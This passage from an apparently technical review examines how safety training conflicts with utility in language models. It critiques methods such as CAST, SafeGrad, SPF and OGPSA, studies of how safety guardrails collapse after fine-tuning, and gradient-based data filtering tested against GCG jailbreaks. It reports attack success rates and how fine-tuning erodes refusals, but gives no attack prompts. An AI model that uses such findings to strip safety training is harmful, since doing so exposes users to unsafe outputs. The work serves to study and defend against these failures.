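Subspace overlap has the same problem, because two runs of the same training don't produce the same principal subspace. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fully fine-tuned two small models on instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code, and repeated each run with a different random seed and a different sample of the data. The table shows the average overlap between the 16 leading output directions of two updates:

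| Updates compared | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data | 0.26–0.32 | 0.34–0.51 |
| Different kinds of data | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.13 |

Random subspaces would overlap by 0.02 to 0.04. Altaf's results also provide an upper reference, the overlap between repeated runs of the same training, that most studies of safety subspaces lack. An overlap of 0.21 between safety training and mathematics training would be most of this upper reference in the Qwen model and about half of it in SmolLM2. Altaf did not test safety training, which might give more stable directions because its refusals are repetitive.

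Another of Altaf's experiments shows that overlap can be a poor measure of what a model learned. Altaf trained the Qwen model with DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers, and trained a control on the same pairs after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of them. The DPO model preferred the better answer in 65% of new pairs, while the control was at chance (51%). Yet their updates overlapped by 0.27, almost as much as the updates from two ordinary DPO runs (0.28).

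This is not very surprising, because swapping a pair at the start of training reverses its gradient, and the overlap ignores signs. Half of the pairs were also the same in both runs, and the model had learned its preferences only moderately well. Still, if the overlap can't distinguish training that taught a preference from training that taught none, we should not expect it to predict changes in behaviour very precisely.

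Some failures to reproduce a result have simpler causes. In Altaf's first runs, which stored the weights in bfloat16, rounding left 77–98% of the weights unchanged, so the measured updates were mostly artefacts. Altaf also found that a published safety-and-instruction-tuned model can be paired with the wrong base model. The main release of the OLMo 2 1B base model had a weight cosine of 0.00 with the fine-tuned version, which evidently came from a different checkpoint. The difference between these two unrelated sets of weights was about as concentrated as a real update, so its spectrum would not have revealed the mistake.

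### Can we compare models of different sizes?

Raw overlaps from models of different sizes aren't comparable, because the chance baseline from *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* depends on both the width of the matrix and the number of directions kept. Suppose we keep 100 directions from each update and measure an overlap of 0.10 in three models:

| Rows in the matrix | Chance baseline | Measured overlap relative to chance |
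|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.049 | 2 times |
| 4,096 | 0.024 | 4 times |
| 8,192 | 0.012 | 8 times |

Keeping a fixed share of the directions would make the baseline the same at every width, for example 0.10 if the share is 10%. An energy threshold keeps a different number of directions for each update, so the baseline would vary.

The baseline also varies within a model. The matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B have between 128 and 4,864 rows, so the baseline for 16 directions ranges from 0.125 down to 0.003. An average over all the matrices should therefore be reported with an average baseline.

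Even this correction is not enough if repeated runs agree more closely in one model than in another. We can adjust for both limits by calculating

$$\frac{\text{overlap} - \text{chance}}{\text{overlap between repeated runs} - \text{chance}}$$

The adjusted overlap for Altaf's different kinds of data is 0.68 for Qwen and 0.26 for SmolLM2, calculated from the midpoint of each range and chance levels of about 0.04 and 0.02. The adjusted overlaps differ by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.7 for the raw overlaps.

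Comparing gradient cosines between models also requires care, because the chance level, the noise and the choice of weights can all differ. A smaller cosine in a larger model is therefore not evidence that scale reduces conflict.

Nearly all the measurements come from small models. The cosines between safety and utility gradients mostly come from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the overlaps between safety and mathematics updates from models with 1 to 7 billion. Li and colleagues tested models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, and the released models in Altaf's study have up to 8 billion.

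In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) measured how well gradient similarity distinguishes insecure code from secure code in models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and found no steady trend with size. Giordani also compared gradients in a 32-billion-parameter model, but only for one of its matrices. Neither study measured conflict between safety and utility, and nobody seems to have measured it in models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

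### Conflict scores for attention heads

*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* provides the most direct test of whether the gradient cosine predicts a loss of utility. Its method, Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning (CAST), scores every attention head before safety training, so developers can train only the heads with low scores. The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-v0.2.

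The first part of the score, $O(h)$, is the gradient conflict of head $h$, calculated as $(1 - \cos)/2$. The safety gradient came from 500 harmful prompts and the utility gradient from 500 MMLU questions.

The second part, sensitivity, measures how much the model relies on the head. The researchers switched off one head at a time and recorded the absolute changes in MMLU accuracy and in the refusal rate. They converted each change to a rank from 0 to 1 among all the heads, written $r_u$ for utility and $r_s$ for safety, and combined the two:

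$$S(h) = e^{\,r_u(h) - r_s(h)} \qquad C(h) = O(h)\,S(h)$$

A head therefore has a high combined score $C$ when its gradients conflict and switching it off affects utility more than safety.

They sorted the heads by score into four equal groups and trained each group separately with LoRA on 10,000 examples, half of them harmless, while freezing the other heads. They then calculated the points of utility lost per point of safety gained. Utility was the average score on two knowledge tests and two math tests, and safety was the share of attacks that failed.

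To see what each part of the score contributes, they also sorted the heads by $O$ alone and by $S$ alone. The table shows the groups sorted by $O$, with the average conflict converted back into a cosine:

| Model | Measure | Most conflict | Second | Third | Least conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Cosine | -0.26 | -0.04 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| | Overall cost | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| | MMLU cost | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
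| Qwen | Cosine | -0.14 | -0.02 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| | Overall cost | 1.19 | 0.95 | 1.61 | 0.16 |
| | MMLU cost | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Mistral | Cosine | -0.22 | -0.02 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| | Overall cost | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| | MMLU cost | 0.54 | 1.07 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The average over all the heads is close to zero in each model, between 0.02 and 0.05. This fits the whole-model cosines from Zhang and colleagues, which were also near zero, and shows how conflict in some heads can offset agreement in others. But sorting heads by a noisy measurement exaggerates the differences between groups, because heads with negative errors tend to end up at one end and those with positive errors at the other. Sorting on one calibration set and computing the group averages on another would remove this bias.

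### How well do the scores predict the cost?

The paper reports these correlations between a group's average score and its cost:

| Model | Cost | Conflict $O$ | Sensitivity $S$ | Combined $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Overall | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| | MMLU | -0.13 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Qwen | Overall | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| | MMLU | 0.52 | -0.10 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | Overall | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
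| | MMLU | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Each correlation is calculated from only four points. When two normally distributed quantities are unrelated, a correlation from four pairs is equally likely to take any value between -1 and 1. A correlation of at least 0.62 would therefore arise by chance 19% of the time, and at least 0.77 about 12% of the time. Llama's 0.96 is harder to dismiss, because a correlation that high would arise by chance only 2% of the time, but the same scores failed to predict the loss on MMLU. The cosine should have worked best there, because the utility gradients came from MMLU questions.

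The combined score did much better, particularly for MMLU. However, its sensitivity term measures how much MMLU accuracy changes when a head is switched off, so the score already contains information about the outcome. The correlations with overall loss of utility, which range from 0.73 to 0.95, are a better test of whether the method generalises.

In Qwen, the correlation mostly reflects which one of the four groups did not cause a large drop in accuracy. After training on the groups sorted by $O$, the model scored between 29% and 35% on the GSM8K mathematics problems for three groups and 84% for the fourth, compared with 91% for the original model. Part of this drop may be a change in format, because the paper's examples of failures after training include models that skipped the working and gave only an answer.

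The sensitivity scores are also higher than expected. If the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula for $S$ can't give an average above 1.18 over all the heads, but the reported group averages imply about 1.7. We would get that average if $r_s$ were zero for nearly every head. One possible reason is that switching off a single head rarely changed the number of refusals. If so, $S$ mainly measures sensitivity to MMLU, and the safety part has little effect on the score.

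### Does it matter which heads are trained?

A control with randomly chosen heads separates the benefit of choosing the right heads from the benefit of training fewer. The table gives average utility after safety training, using the combined score to choose the groups:

| Heads trained | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.1 | 76.9 | 35.5 |
| All | 36.8 | 49.9 | 26.1 |
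| Random quarter | 57.8 | 70.5 | 30.9 |
| Highest-scoring quarter | 56.0 | 54.8 | 19.3 |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | 61.3 | 73.3 | 32.5 |

Training the lowest-scoring quarter of heads preserved the most utility in every model. But training a random quarter gave 74–88% of the improvement over training all the heads, and choosing heads by score added only 1.7 to 3.5 points. The random quarter also produced slightly higher safety scores in Llama and Mistral. The score was more useful for identifying heads to avoid, at least in Qwen and Mistral, where training the highest-scoring quarter did much worse than training a random one.

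Another result from Llama is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that a small group of high-conflict heads causes most of the damage. Training all the heads reduced average utility to 36.8, but leaving out the highest-scoring quarter gave 56.0, and leaving out the lowest-scoring quarter gave 57.8. Either choice avoided most of the collapse, so the damage from training all the heads isn't the sum of the damage from each group.

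The ranking also changed with the calibration data. The researchers repeated the experiment with only 100 MMLU questions, and then with 100 GSM8K problems. These are the average utility scores after training each group:

| Model | Calibration set | Highest $C$ | Second | Third | Lowest $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 500 MMLU | 56.0 | 57.3 | 58.7 | 61.3 |
| | 100 MMLU | 55.6 | 57.9 | 59.1 | 63.2 |
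| | 100 GSM8K | 59.4 | 58.4 | 62.1 | 54.7 |
| Qwen | 500 MMLU | 54.8 | 53.0 | 53.9 | 73.3 |
| | 100 MMLU | 73.9 | 64.9 | 72.7 | 74.7 |
| | 100 GSM8K | 73.1 | 76.0 | 61.2 | 72.6 |

With GSM8K, the supposedly safest group in Llama became the worst. Its accuracy on GSM8K itself was 63.4%, compared with 70.2% for the group with the highest score. The paper suggests that switching off one head rarely breaks a chain of reasoning, because other heads can compensate, so the sensitivity score misses heads that matter for mathematics. This explanation is plausible, and it means a map of conflict made with one kind of utility data can be misleading for another.

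The method is robust to a smaller calibration set for Llama but not for Qwen, although the paper calls it robust. With 100 MMLU questions, training Qwen's highest-scoring group reduced utility by only 3 points, compared with 22 points with 500 questions. It also improved safety more than training the lowest-scoring group did. By the paper's measure, training the highest-scoring group lost slightly less utility per point of safety gained (0.11 points, against 0.12 for the lowest-scoring group).

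Some of this instability may come from the training runs. All the GSM8K and MATH scores in the experiments with 100 examples correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 500. That would be very unlikely for averages over three seeds, so these are probably single runs. Small calibration sets also measure sensitivity coarsely, since accuracy on 100 questions can change only in steps of one percentage point.

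CAST measures and trains only the query projections, the matrices that help determine which tokens each attention head attends to. In Llama-3.1-8B, these contain about 7% of the weights. The experiments don't show whether gradient conflict predicts losses from training the feed-forward matrices, which hold most of the remaining weights.

### Does similar data predict a loss of safety?

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) compared data instead of weights, testing whether safety training wears off more easily when its examples resemble those in later fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-2 base models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, using either 1,000 or 5,000 refusal examples from a set of 7,774.

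They chose these examples by the cosine between their activations and those of the later fine-tuning data, taken from the last token in the final layer of a model without safety training. One version used the most similar examples, one used the least similar and one used a random selection. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers after fine-tuning on two harmless datasets, Alpaca and SAMSum (summaries of chat conversations):

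| Model | Safety examples | Later data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 5,000 | Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| | | SAMSum | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| | 1,000 | Alpaca | 48.3 | 56.3 | 45.3 |
| | | SAMSum | 55.0 | 48.7 | 47.7 |
| Llama-2 13B | 5,000 | Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| | | SAMSum | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |
| | 1,000 | Alpaca | 56.0 | 59.3 | 50.3 |
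| | | SAMSum | 85.7 | 80.0 | 77.0 |

The least similar examples gave a safer model than the most similar ones in all eight comparisons, and in seven of another eight that used more damaging fine-tuning data. The paper reports a maximum benefit of 10.33 percentage points. But random examples were worse than the most similar ones in three of the four Alpaca comparisons, so the risk didn't rise steadily with similarity.

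The effect is also smaller than the headline figure suggests. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the gap averaged 6.9 points across all eight comparisons. But the models trained on the least similar examples were already 5 to 6 points safer on average before any later fine-tuning, so most of the gap may come from better initial safety training rather than greater durability. The 7-billion-parameter models started out almost equally safe, and their final gap averaged only 2.6 points. The number of safety examples made a bigger difference. With all 7,774 examples, the share of unsafe answers after Alpaca training was 32.3%.

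The most similar examples were probably also less varied, since their similarity scores fell in a narrow range. A model trained on refusals of only a few kinds of request might lose that behavior more easily, whatever data it is later trained on. Comparing equally varied sets with high and low similarity would separate these explanations.

The variety of the fine-tuning data also seems to matter. In a preliminary experiment, *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* compared two ways of choosing 100 harmless Alpaca examples to weaken the safety of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Examples whose activations resembled those of openly harmful data led to 40.7% unsafe answers, compared with 56.3% for examples from a cluster of similar requests for lists, which were chosen without using harmful data. With examples from Dolly, the figures were 52.3% and 68.7%. Similarity to harmful data was therefore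 not the best predictor of damage, although the researchers picked a type of cluster that earlier work had linked to a loss of safety.

### Does gradient similarity identify damaging examples?

Gradient similarity has done better at ranking individual training examples, and the best evidence comes from an experiment that removed the examples it flagged. Reddy and colleagues computed gradients for all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, and compared them with the gradients of unsafe answers. They removed the most similar 20%, fine-tuned three small models on the rest, and attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three seeds:

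| Model | All data | After removal by a language-model judge | After removal by gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7 | 47.3 | 37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| Olmo-2-1B | 48 | 46 | 41 |

Removing the same number of random examples was also less effective. Utility mostly stayed close to that of models trained on all the data. The gradients came only from the last four layers of a fourth model, Qwen3-0.6B. A ranking of examples can therefore carry over from one model to another, even when the values are not comparable.

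Most attacks that worked before the filtering still worked afterwards, so the flagged examples account for only part of the vulnerability. The filtering result therefore doesn't show that the similarity can forecast how much safety a model will lose.

Results were more mixed when Reddy and colleagues tried to link insecure code to the harmful behaviour it can cause in unrelated conversations. They compared random pairs of one insecure and one secure code example to see which had the gradient more similar to that of the model's harmful answers, where guessing would pick the insecure one 50% of the time. It was the insecure one in 86.5% of pairs for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, but in only 60.4% for a Qwen model. Both models were already misaligned, so the researchers were explaining the misalignment after the fact rather than predicting it.

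### Does a concentrated update mean fragile safety?

If safety occupies only a few directions, later training or an attack might disrupt it more easily, so the concentration of an update is another possible predictor. But measures of concentration disagree. For Altaf's instruction-trained Qwen model, 97% of the update's singular values were at least 1% as large as the largest, nearly the same share as for random noise. Yet its stable rank, the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction, was 4.5 times lower than for noise. Both results are correct because the update had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones.

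Training unrelated to alignment also produces concentrated updates. In Qwen, training on instructions, Wikipedia or code gave almost the same stable rank. The most concentrated update came from Wikipedia articles with shuffled words, which teach a model little beyond word frequencies.

*When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that the concentration of the safety update did not track resistance to jailbreaks across five models. The model with the most concentrated update was robust.

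## Does removing the conflicting component reduce the loss?

A conflict score can correlate with a loss of utility without measuring its cause. Some training methods provide a more direct test because they remove the conflicting part of a gradient at each step. If the measured conflict causes the damage, removing it should help more than removing an unrelated part of the same size. These methods reduce the damage, often by a lot, but their experiments rarely include this comparison.

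### What the methods remove

SafeGrad, the method of Yi and colleagues, changes the utility gradient only when its inner product with the safety gradient is negative. It then subtracts the part that lies along the safety gradient. With the earlier safety gradient $(3, 4)$ and utility gradient $(4, -4)$, the inner product is -4, and the new utility gradient is

$$g_u' = g_u - \frac{\langle g_u, g_s \rangle}{\|g_s\|^2}\, g_s = (4, -4) + \frac{4}{25}(3, 4) = (4.48, -3.36)$$

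The remaining gradient is perpendicular to the safety gradient, so a small step along it leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order. The removed component's share of the original gradient's squared length equals the squared cosine between the two gradients, which is 2% here. It would be 2.6% at the cosine of -0.16 that Yi and colleagues measured on wholly harmful data.

Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), from Sun and colleagues, protects utility during safety training by removing one or two utility directions from the safety gradient at every step. In the example, this turns $(3, 4)$ into $(3.5, 3.5)$. OGPSA removes these directions whatever the sign of the inner product between the safety and utility gradients. If the utility gradient were $(-4, 4)$, a safety step would lower the utility loss, and OGPSA would remove the part of the step that lowers it.

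Zhang and colleagues call their method safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF). When the inner product over the whole model is negative, SPF computes the safety gradient of a single refusal, finds its leading $k$ left singular vectors in each block of weights, and removes the part of the utility gradient that lies in their span. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and $k = 10$, this removes 40,960 dimensions, whereas SafeGrad removes one dimension from the entire model.

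Much of what SPF removes may not conflict with safety at all. Suppose the safety and utility gradients of one matrix are

$$G_s = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad G_u = \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 & 5 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The only conflict is in the top-left entry. SafeGrad would set that entry to zero and leave the rest unchanged. SPF with $k = 1$ would delete the whole top row, which holds 74% of the utility gradient's energy.

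SPF can also leave a conflict in place. In the earlier example, the safety gradient has diagonal entries 10, 0 and -1, and the utility gradient has 0, 10 and 1. The leading safety direction is the first axis, where the utility gradient is zero, so SPF with $k = 1$ would detect the conflict but remove nothing from the utility gradient.

| Method | Gradient it changes | When | What it removes | Extra safety loss |
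|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad | Utility | Negative inner product | One direction | Yes |
| SPF | Utility | Negative inner product | $k$ output directions per block | No |
| OGPSA | Safety | Every step | One or two directions | Safety is the training task |

All three then pass the result to an optimiser such as Adam, which can bring back some of the conflict.

### Projection or extra safety training?

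Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT on film-review labels mixed with 5% to 25% harmful examples. On average, the model answered 49.36% of harmful requests unsafely after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.02% after SafeGrad. Accuracy on the reviews was almost the same (94.3% and 93.7%). The reductions were similar for Llama-3-8B (from 53.1% to 2.9%) and Qwen2.5-7B (from 45.5% to 5.8%).

However, SafeGrad doesn't only project. At every step it also adds the safety gradient, multiplied by a weight $\rho$ that is 1 by default. Ordinary fine-tuning has no safety gradient, so the comparison changes two things at once. The two are also closely related. When the gradients conflict, SafeGrad's full step is

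$$g_u' + \rho\, g_s = g_u + \left(\rho - \frac{\langle g_u, g_s \rangle}{\|g_s\|^2}\right) g_s$$

This is an ordinary weighted sum of the original gradients with a larger weight on safety. In the example, the weight rises from 1 to 1.16, and the step direction changes from $(7, 0)$ to $(7.48, 0.64)$.

The extra weight equals $-\cos(g_u, g_s) \times \|g_u\| / \|g_s\|$, so it grows as the safety gradient gets shorter. If the safety gradient were $(0.3, 0.4)$, the total weight would be 2.6. This could be an advantage with the KL loss that SafeGrad uses, whose gradient starts at zero. Early in training, a fixed weight on such a short gradient would do little to counter a harmful step, while projection cancels the harmful part in full. But the KL gradient grows as soon as the model drifts, so a fixed weight might soon work about as well.

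The closest published comparison is with SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the customer's data. With 20% harmful data, the share of unsafe answers was 32.7% for SafeInstr and 11.7% for a version of SafeGrad that uses the ordinary refusal loss. Both had 100 safety examples, but SafeInstr mixed them with 1,000 customer examples, so the safety gradient had about a tenth of the customer gradient's weight. SafeGrad weights the two gradients equally. This difference in weight could explain the gap even if projection had no effect.

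The choice of safety loss matters. With 10% harmful data and 10 safety examples, SafeGrad produced 31.5% unsafe answers with the refusal loss and 4.6% with the KL loss, using the same projection rule in both runs. A run with the KL loss and no projection would show how much projection adds, but the main experiments don't include one.

Gao and colleagues did run this kind of control for their own method, NeuronGuard. When the safety and task gradients conflict, NeuronGuard projects one of them, chosen at random. They compared this with adding the gradients unchanged and with projecting both, using the same safety loss throughout. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on film reviews. The jailbreak column averages five attacks, and the last attack switches off neurons important for safety.

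| Training step | Jailbreak success (%) | Neuron attack success (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 12.2 | 80 | 59 |
| Both gradients projected | 12.2 | 22 | 66 |
| One gradient projected, chosen at random | 0.8 | 4 | 92 |

This appears to be the best evidence that projection itself matters, but the task has two possible labels, so 59% is not far above guessing.

The middle row is hard to reconcile with that interpretation. Let $a$ and $b$ be the extra weights that projection gives to the task and safety gradients. Projecting both gradients produces the step $(1 + a)g_u + (1 + b)g_s$. Projecting one at random produces either $g_u + (1 + b)g_s$ or $(1 + a)g_u + g_s$, which average to

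$$\left(1 + \frac{a}{2}\right) g_u + \left(1 + \frac{b}{2}\right) g_s$$

This is exactly halfway between projecting both and projecting neither, so it would be strange for it to reach 92% accuracy when those two reached 66% and 59%. Raising the weight of NeuronGuard's safety loss from 0.5 to 2, a much larger change in weighting, also only lowered accuracy from 93% to 89%. The random choice may help in some way that the average doesn't capture, but unstable training in the two weaker versions seems at least as likely an explanation.

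### Could a tuned loss weight do the same?

SafeGrad amounts to reweighting two gradients, so the obvious baseline is a well-chosen fixed weight. Multi-task learning researchers debated this comparison in 2022, two years after Yu and colleagues introduced gradient surgery. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) ran large experiments on language and vision tasks and found that specialised multi-task optimisers gave no improvement over what ordinary optimisation of a weighted average of the losses could achieve.

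Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, using an even simpler baseline, the plain sum of the losses. With standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques, this sum matched or beat the complex methods in supervised and reinforcement learning. They suggest that many of those methods work partly as regularisers, restraining training in a generally useful way. If so, a benefit from projection wouldn't show that conflict had been the problem.

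Neither study tested safety training, which differs in at least one respect. A service that fine-tunes models for customers can't tune the weight between the safety and utility losses for every customer's task. Zhang and colleagues argue against fixed weights for this reason. They varied the weight for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four kinds of task. A fairly wide range of weights worked for code generation, but only a narrow range worked for mathematics, and some of the good ranges barely overlapped.

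That is a good practical reason to prefer an adaptive method, but it doesn't show that conflict causes the damage. A different weight for each task might still do as well as projection. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on mixed mathematical and harmful data, DeepAlign, which minimises a weighted sum of safety and utility losses, reduced attack success to 1.5% with a mathematics accuracy of 83.6%. SPF did somewhat better, at 0.0% and 84.7%, and needed one safety example instead of 256, but DeepAlign provided most of the protection without projection.

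SafeGrad's results also suggest that a fixed weight might not need much tuning with a KL loss. When Yi and colleagues varied the weight $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100, the share of unsafe answers stayed between 3.4% and 4.4%, and accuracy fell by only about a point. These runs all included projection. Repeating them without it would take little compute and would show whether the results still vary so little.

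### Why does SPF make models safer than they were?

SPF has a cleaner design than SafeGrad because it never adds a safety gradient to the step. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning and after SPF:

| Data | Model | Before | Ordinary | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 1.9 |
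| | Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 24.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 12.4 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| | Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 29.4 | 1.8 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 14.5 | 0.3 |

Utility hardly suffered. Llama's accuracy after mathematics training was 84.7% with SPF and 84.9% without it, up from 76.7% before training.

In the mathematics results, Mistral should have stayed near 23.6% if SPF only prevented damage, but it fell to 1.8%. Zhang and colleagues explain that SPF cancels steps that would raise the safety loss and keeps steps that happen to lower it.

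Suppose the inner product of the safety and utility gradients varies between steps, following a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. With a learning rate of $\eta$, ordinary gradient descent would leave the safety loss unchanged on average, to first order. If a filter cancels all the steps where the inner product is negative, the safety loss falls by about $0.4\,\eta s$ per step, even though there was no net conflict to remove.

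The harmful data fits this explanation. Nearly every step on it should conflict with safety, so there would be few helpful steps to keep, and all three models ended within half a point of where they started. (This test was short. A hundred examples in batches of 64 give about ten steps in five passes, though SPF also kept attack success low in longer runs.)

SPF's success on mathematics shows that selecting steps by their effect on one refusal makes the model refuse more. It doesn't show that ordinary mathematics training conflicts with safety on balance. A useful control would train on that refusal directly, without projection. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a single safety example can restore a damaged model's alignment, so this control might do very well.

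The results on harmful data are stronger evidence that removal itself helps, because the filter can do little to train the model there. They still don't show that the removed directions are special. The control with short replies to harmless requests would help test this too. If removing the leading directions of their gradient gave similar protection, that would suggest the original directions are not special. Removing ten random directions would be a weaker control because they hold so little of the gradient's energy.

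Two of Zhang and colleagues' other experiments provide some evidence that it matters which directions are removed. In one, they replaced the general refusal with refusals about particular kinds of harm, such as breaking into a wireless network. Each specific refusal nearly eliminated successful attacks of the same kind but didn't always protect against other kinds. The number of removed directions was presumably the same, so the directions' content must have made the difference. In the other experiment, they varied $k$ on mixed mathematical and harmful data. Removing ten directions prevented almost all unsafe answers, while removing 100 or 1,000 added little safety and noticeably reduced mathematical accuracy.

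Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that projection barely slows learning. The proof assumes that the removed subspace is random and independent of the utility gradient, so that removing ten directions out of 4,096 would remove about 0.2% of the gradient's energy. But SPF removes the subspace only when the two gradients conflict, which undermines the assumption of independence. Without independence, projection could remove as much as 45% of the energy in Llama's mathematics gradient. The measured accuracies are better evidence that projection barely slows learning.

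### Does the direction matter for utility?

OGPSA comes closest to a proper test of direction because Sun and colleagues tried several versions of the same size. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on safety data and removed different utility directions. The helpfulness direction came from general instruction data, and the truthfulness direction came from data about false statements. SimpleQA tests short factual answers, and HHH tests whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers.

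| Directions removed | StrongREJECT (safety) | SimpleQA | IFEval | HHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 1.57 | 63.2 | 87.5 |
| Helpfulness | 72.8 | 1.94 | 62.5 | 88.7 |
| Truthfulness | 70.7 | 3.17 | 61.7 | 87.5 |
| Average of the two | 72.9 | 3.28 | 61.0 | 89.2 |
| Both, separately | 72.6 | 3.35 | 63.4 | 90.7 |

The original model scored 3.33 on SimpleQA. Removing the truthfulness direction preserved nearly all of that score, but removing the helpfulness direction preserved little. Both versions removed one direction, so the number of directions can't explain the difference. We would expect this result if interference with a particular ability caused its loss.

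The rest of the table is less supportive. IFEval barely changed under DPO, and removing a single direction made it slightly worse. More surprisingly, every version improved safety. Projection can only shorten the safety gradient, so to first order each step should lower the safety loss less than before. The regularising effect that Kurin and colleagues describe might explain the nine-point gain in safety, which removing conflict with utility does not.

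Another experiment varied how often OGPSA recomputed its two directions. The SimpleQA score was 3.35 when it updated them every five steps. When it computed them only once, at the start, the score was 1.50, about the same as with no projection. The fixed directions are a partial control because OGPSA still removed two directions at every step. But the model has billions of weights, so two directions that no longer match the current gradients probably remove almost nothing, and the control doesn't match the size of the removed component.

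To match the size as well, a researcher could construct an artificial direction with the same cosine to the safety gradient as the real utility direction. If $\hat{g}$ is the safety gradient scaled to length 1, $c$ is that cosine and $n$ is a random perpendicular vector of length 1, the artificial direction is

$$u = c\,\hat{g} + \sqrt{1 - c^2}\; n$$

Removing the component along $u$ takes away the same share $c^2$ of the energy, leaving a slightly shorter and noisier safety gradient with no particular protection for utility. If this preserved SimpleQA as well as OGPSA does, the conflict would not have been the cause. The same construction would work for SafeGrad.

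Sun and colleagues do report a baseline that tests whether a smaller change would be enough. It averages the weights of the safety-trained model with those of the original, which shrinks the whole update without changing its direction. The table gives the StrongREJECT score, then the IFEval score:

| Model and training | Ordinary | Averaged weights | OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 97.3 / 57.1 | 77.3 / 64.0 | 94.8 / 60.3 |
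| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 97.7 / 41.2 | 73.2 / 63.4 | 85.9 / 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 90.5 / 57.3 | 66.7 / 61.7 | 87.4 / 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 63.6 / 63.2 | 50.1 / 62.5 | 72.6 / 63.4 |

OGPSA did better than averaging on both scores in three of the four cases. In the fourth, averaging preserved more instruction following but lost 17.5 points of safety. A smaller update therefore doesn't seem to explain all of OGPSA's benefit, although a single averaging weight doesn't show the full range of possible trade-offs. However, OGPSA reduced the safety score of the DPO-trained Llama by almost 12 points.

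The headline figures for OGPSA are less convincing than these individual scores. After supervised training followed by DPO, OGPSA raised the "average gain" from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen and from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama. These figures match the average percentage change from the original model across ten benchmarks, so a benchmark on which the original model scored very low has a large influence. Llama's SimpleQA score rose from 0.28 to 3.28, compared with 1.90 for the original model. This adds 15.8 percentage points to Llama's average gain, more than the entire reported improvement. For Qwen, SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 percentage points of improvement.

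The benefit also did not vary consistently with model size. With supervised training, OGPSA raised IFEval by 6.7 points in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 2.6 points in the 3-billion-parameter model and 5.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model, while safety fell by one to three points. With DPO, the IFEval gains were 6.3, 0.4 and 0.2 points. Conflict may have been a smaller part of the problem in the DPO runs on the larger models, where ordinary training had lowered IFEval only slightly.

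OGPSA uses more computation than ordinary training. One supervised run took 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA and 1 hour 49 minutes with ordinary training. Mixing in 10,000 general examples took 4 hours 5 minutes and often badly weakened the safety training. Sun and colleagues call for stronger baselines with equal computation.

### Protecting weights and repairing layers

*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of freezing 10% of the parameters while training Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics. The first freezes the most safety-sensitive 10% of the original weights. The second rewrites each weight matrix in new coordinates, based on the main directions of the model's activations on harmful requests and refusals, and then freezes the 10% of coefficients with the largest safety gradients. Jailbreaks succeeded 9.2% of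 the time with the first method, 6.9% with the second and 20.8% when nothing was frozen. Mathematics accuracy was 40.4%, 39.0% and 41.2%, respectively.

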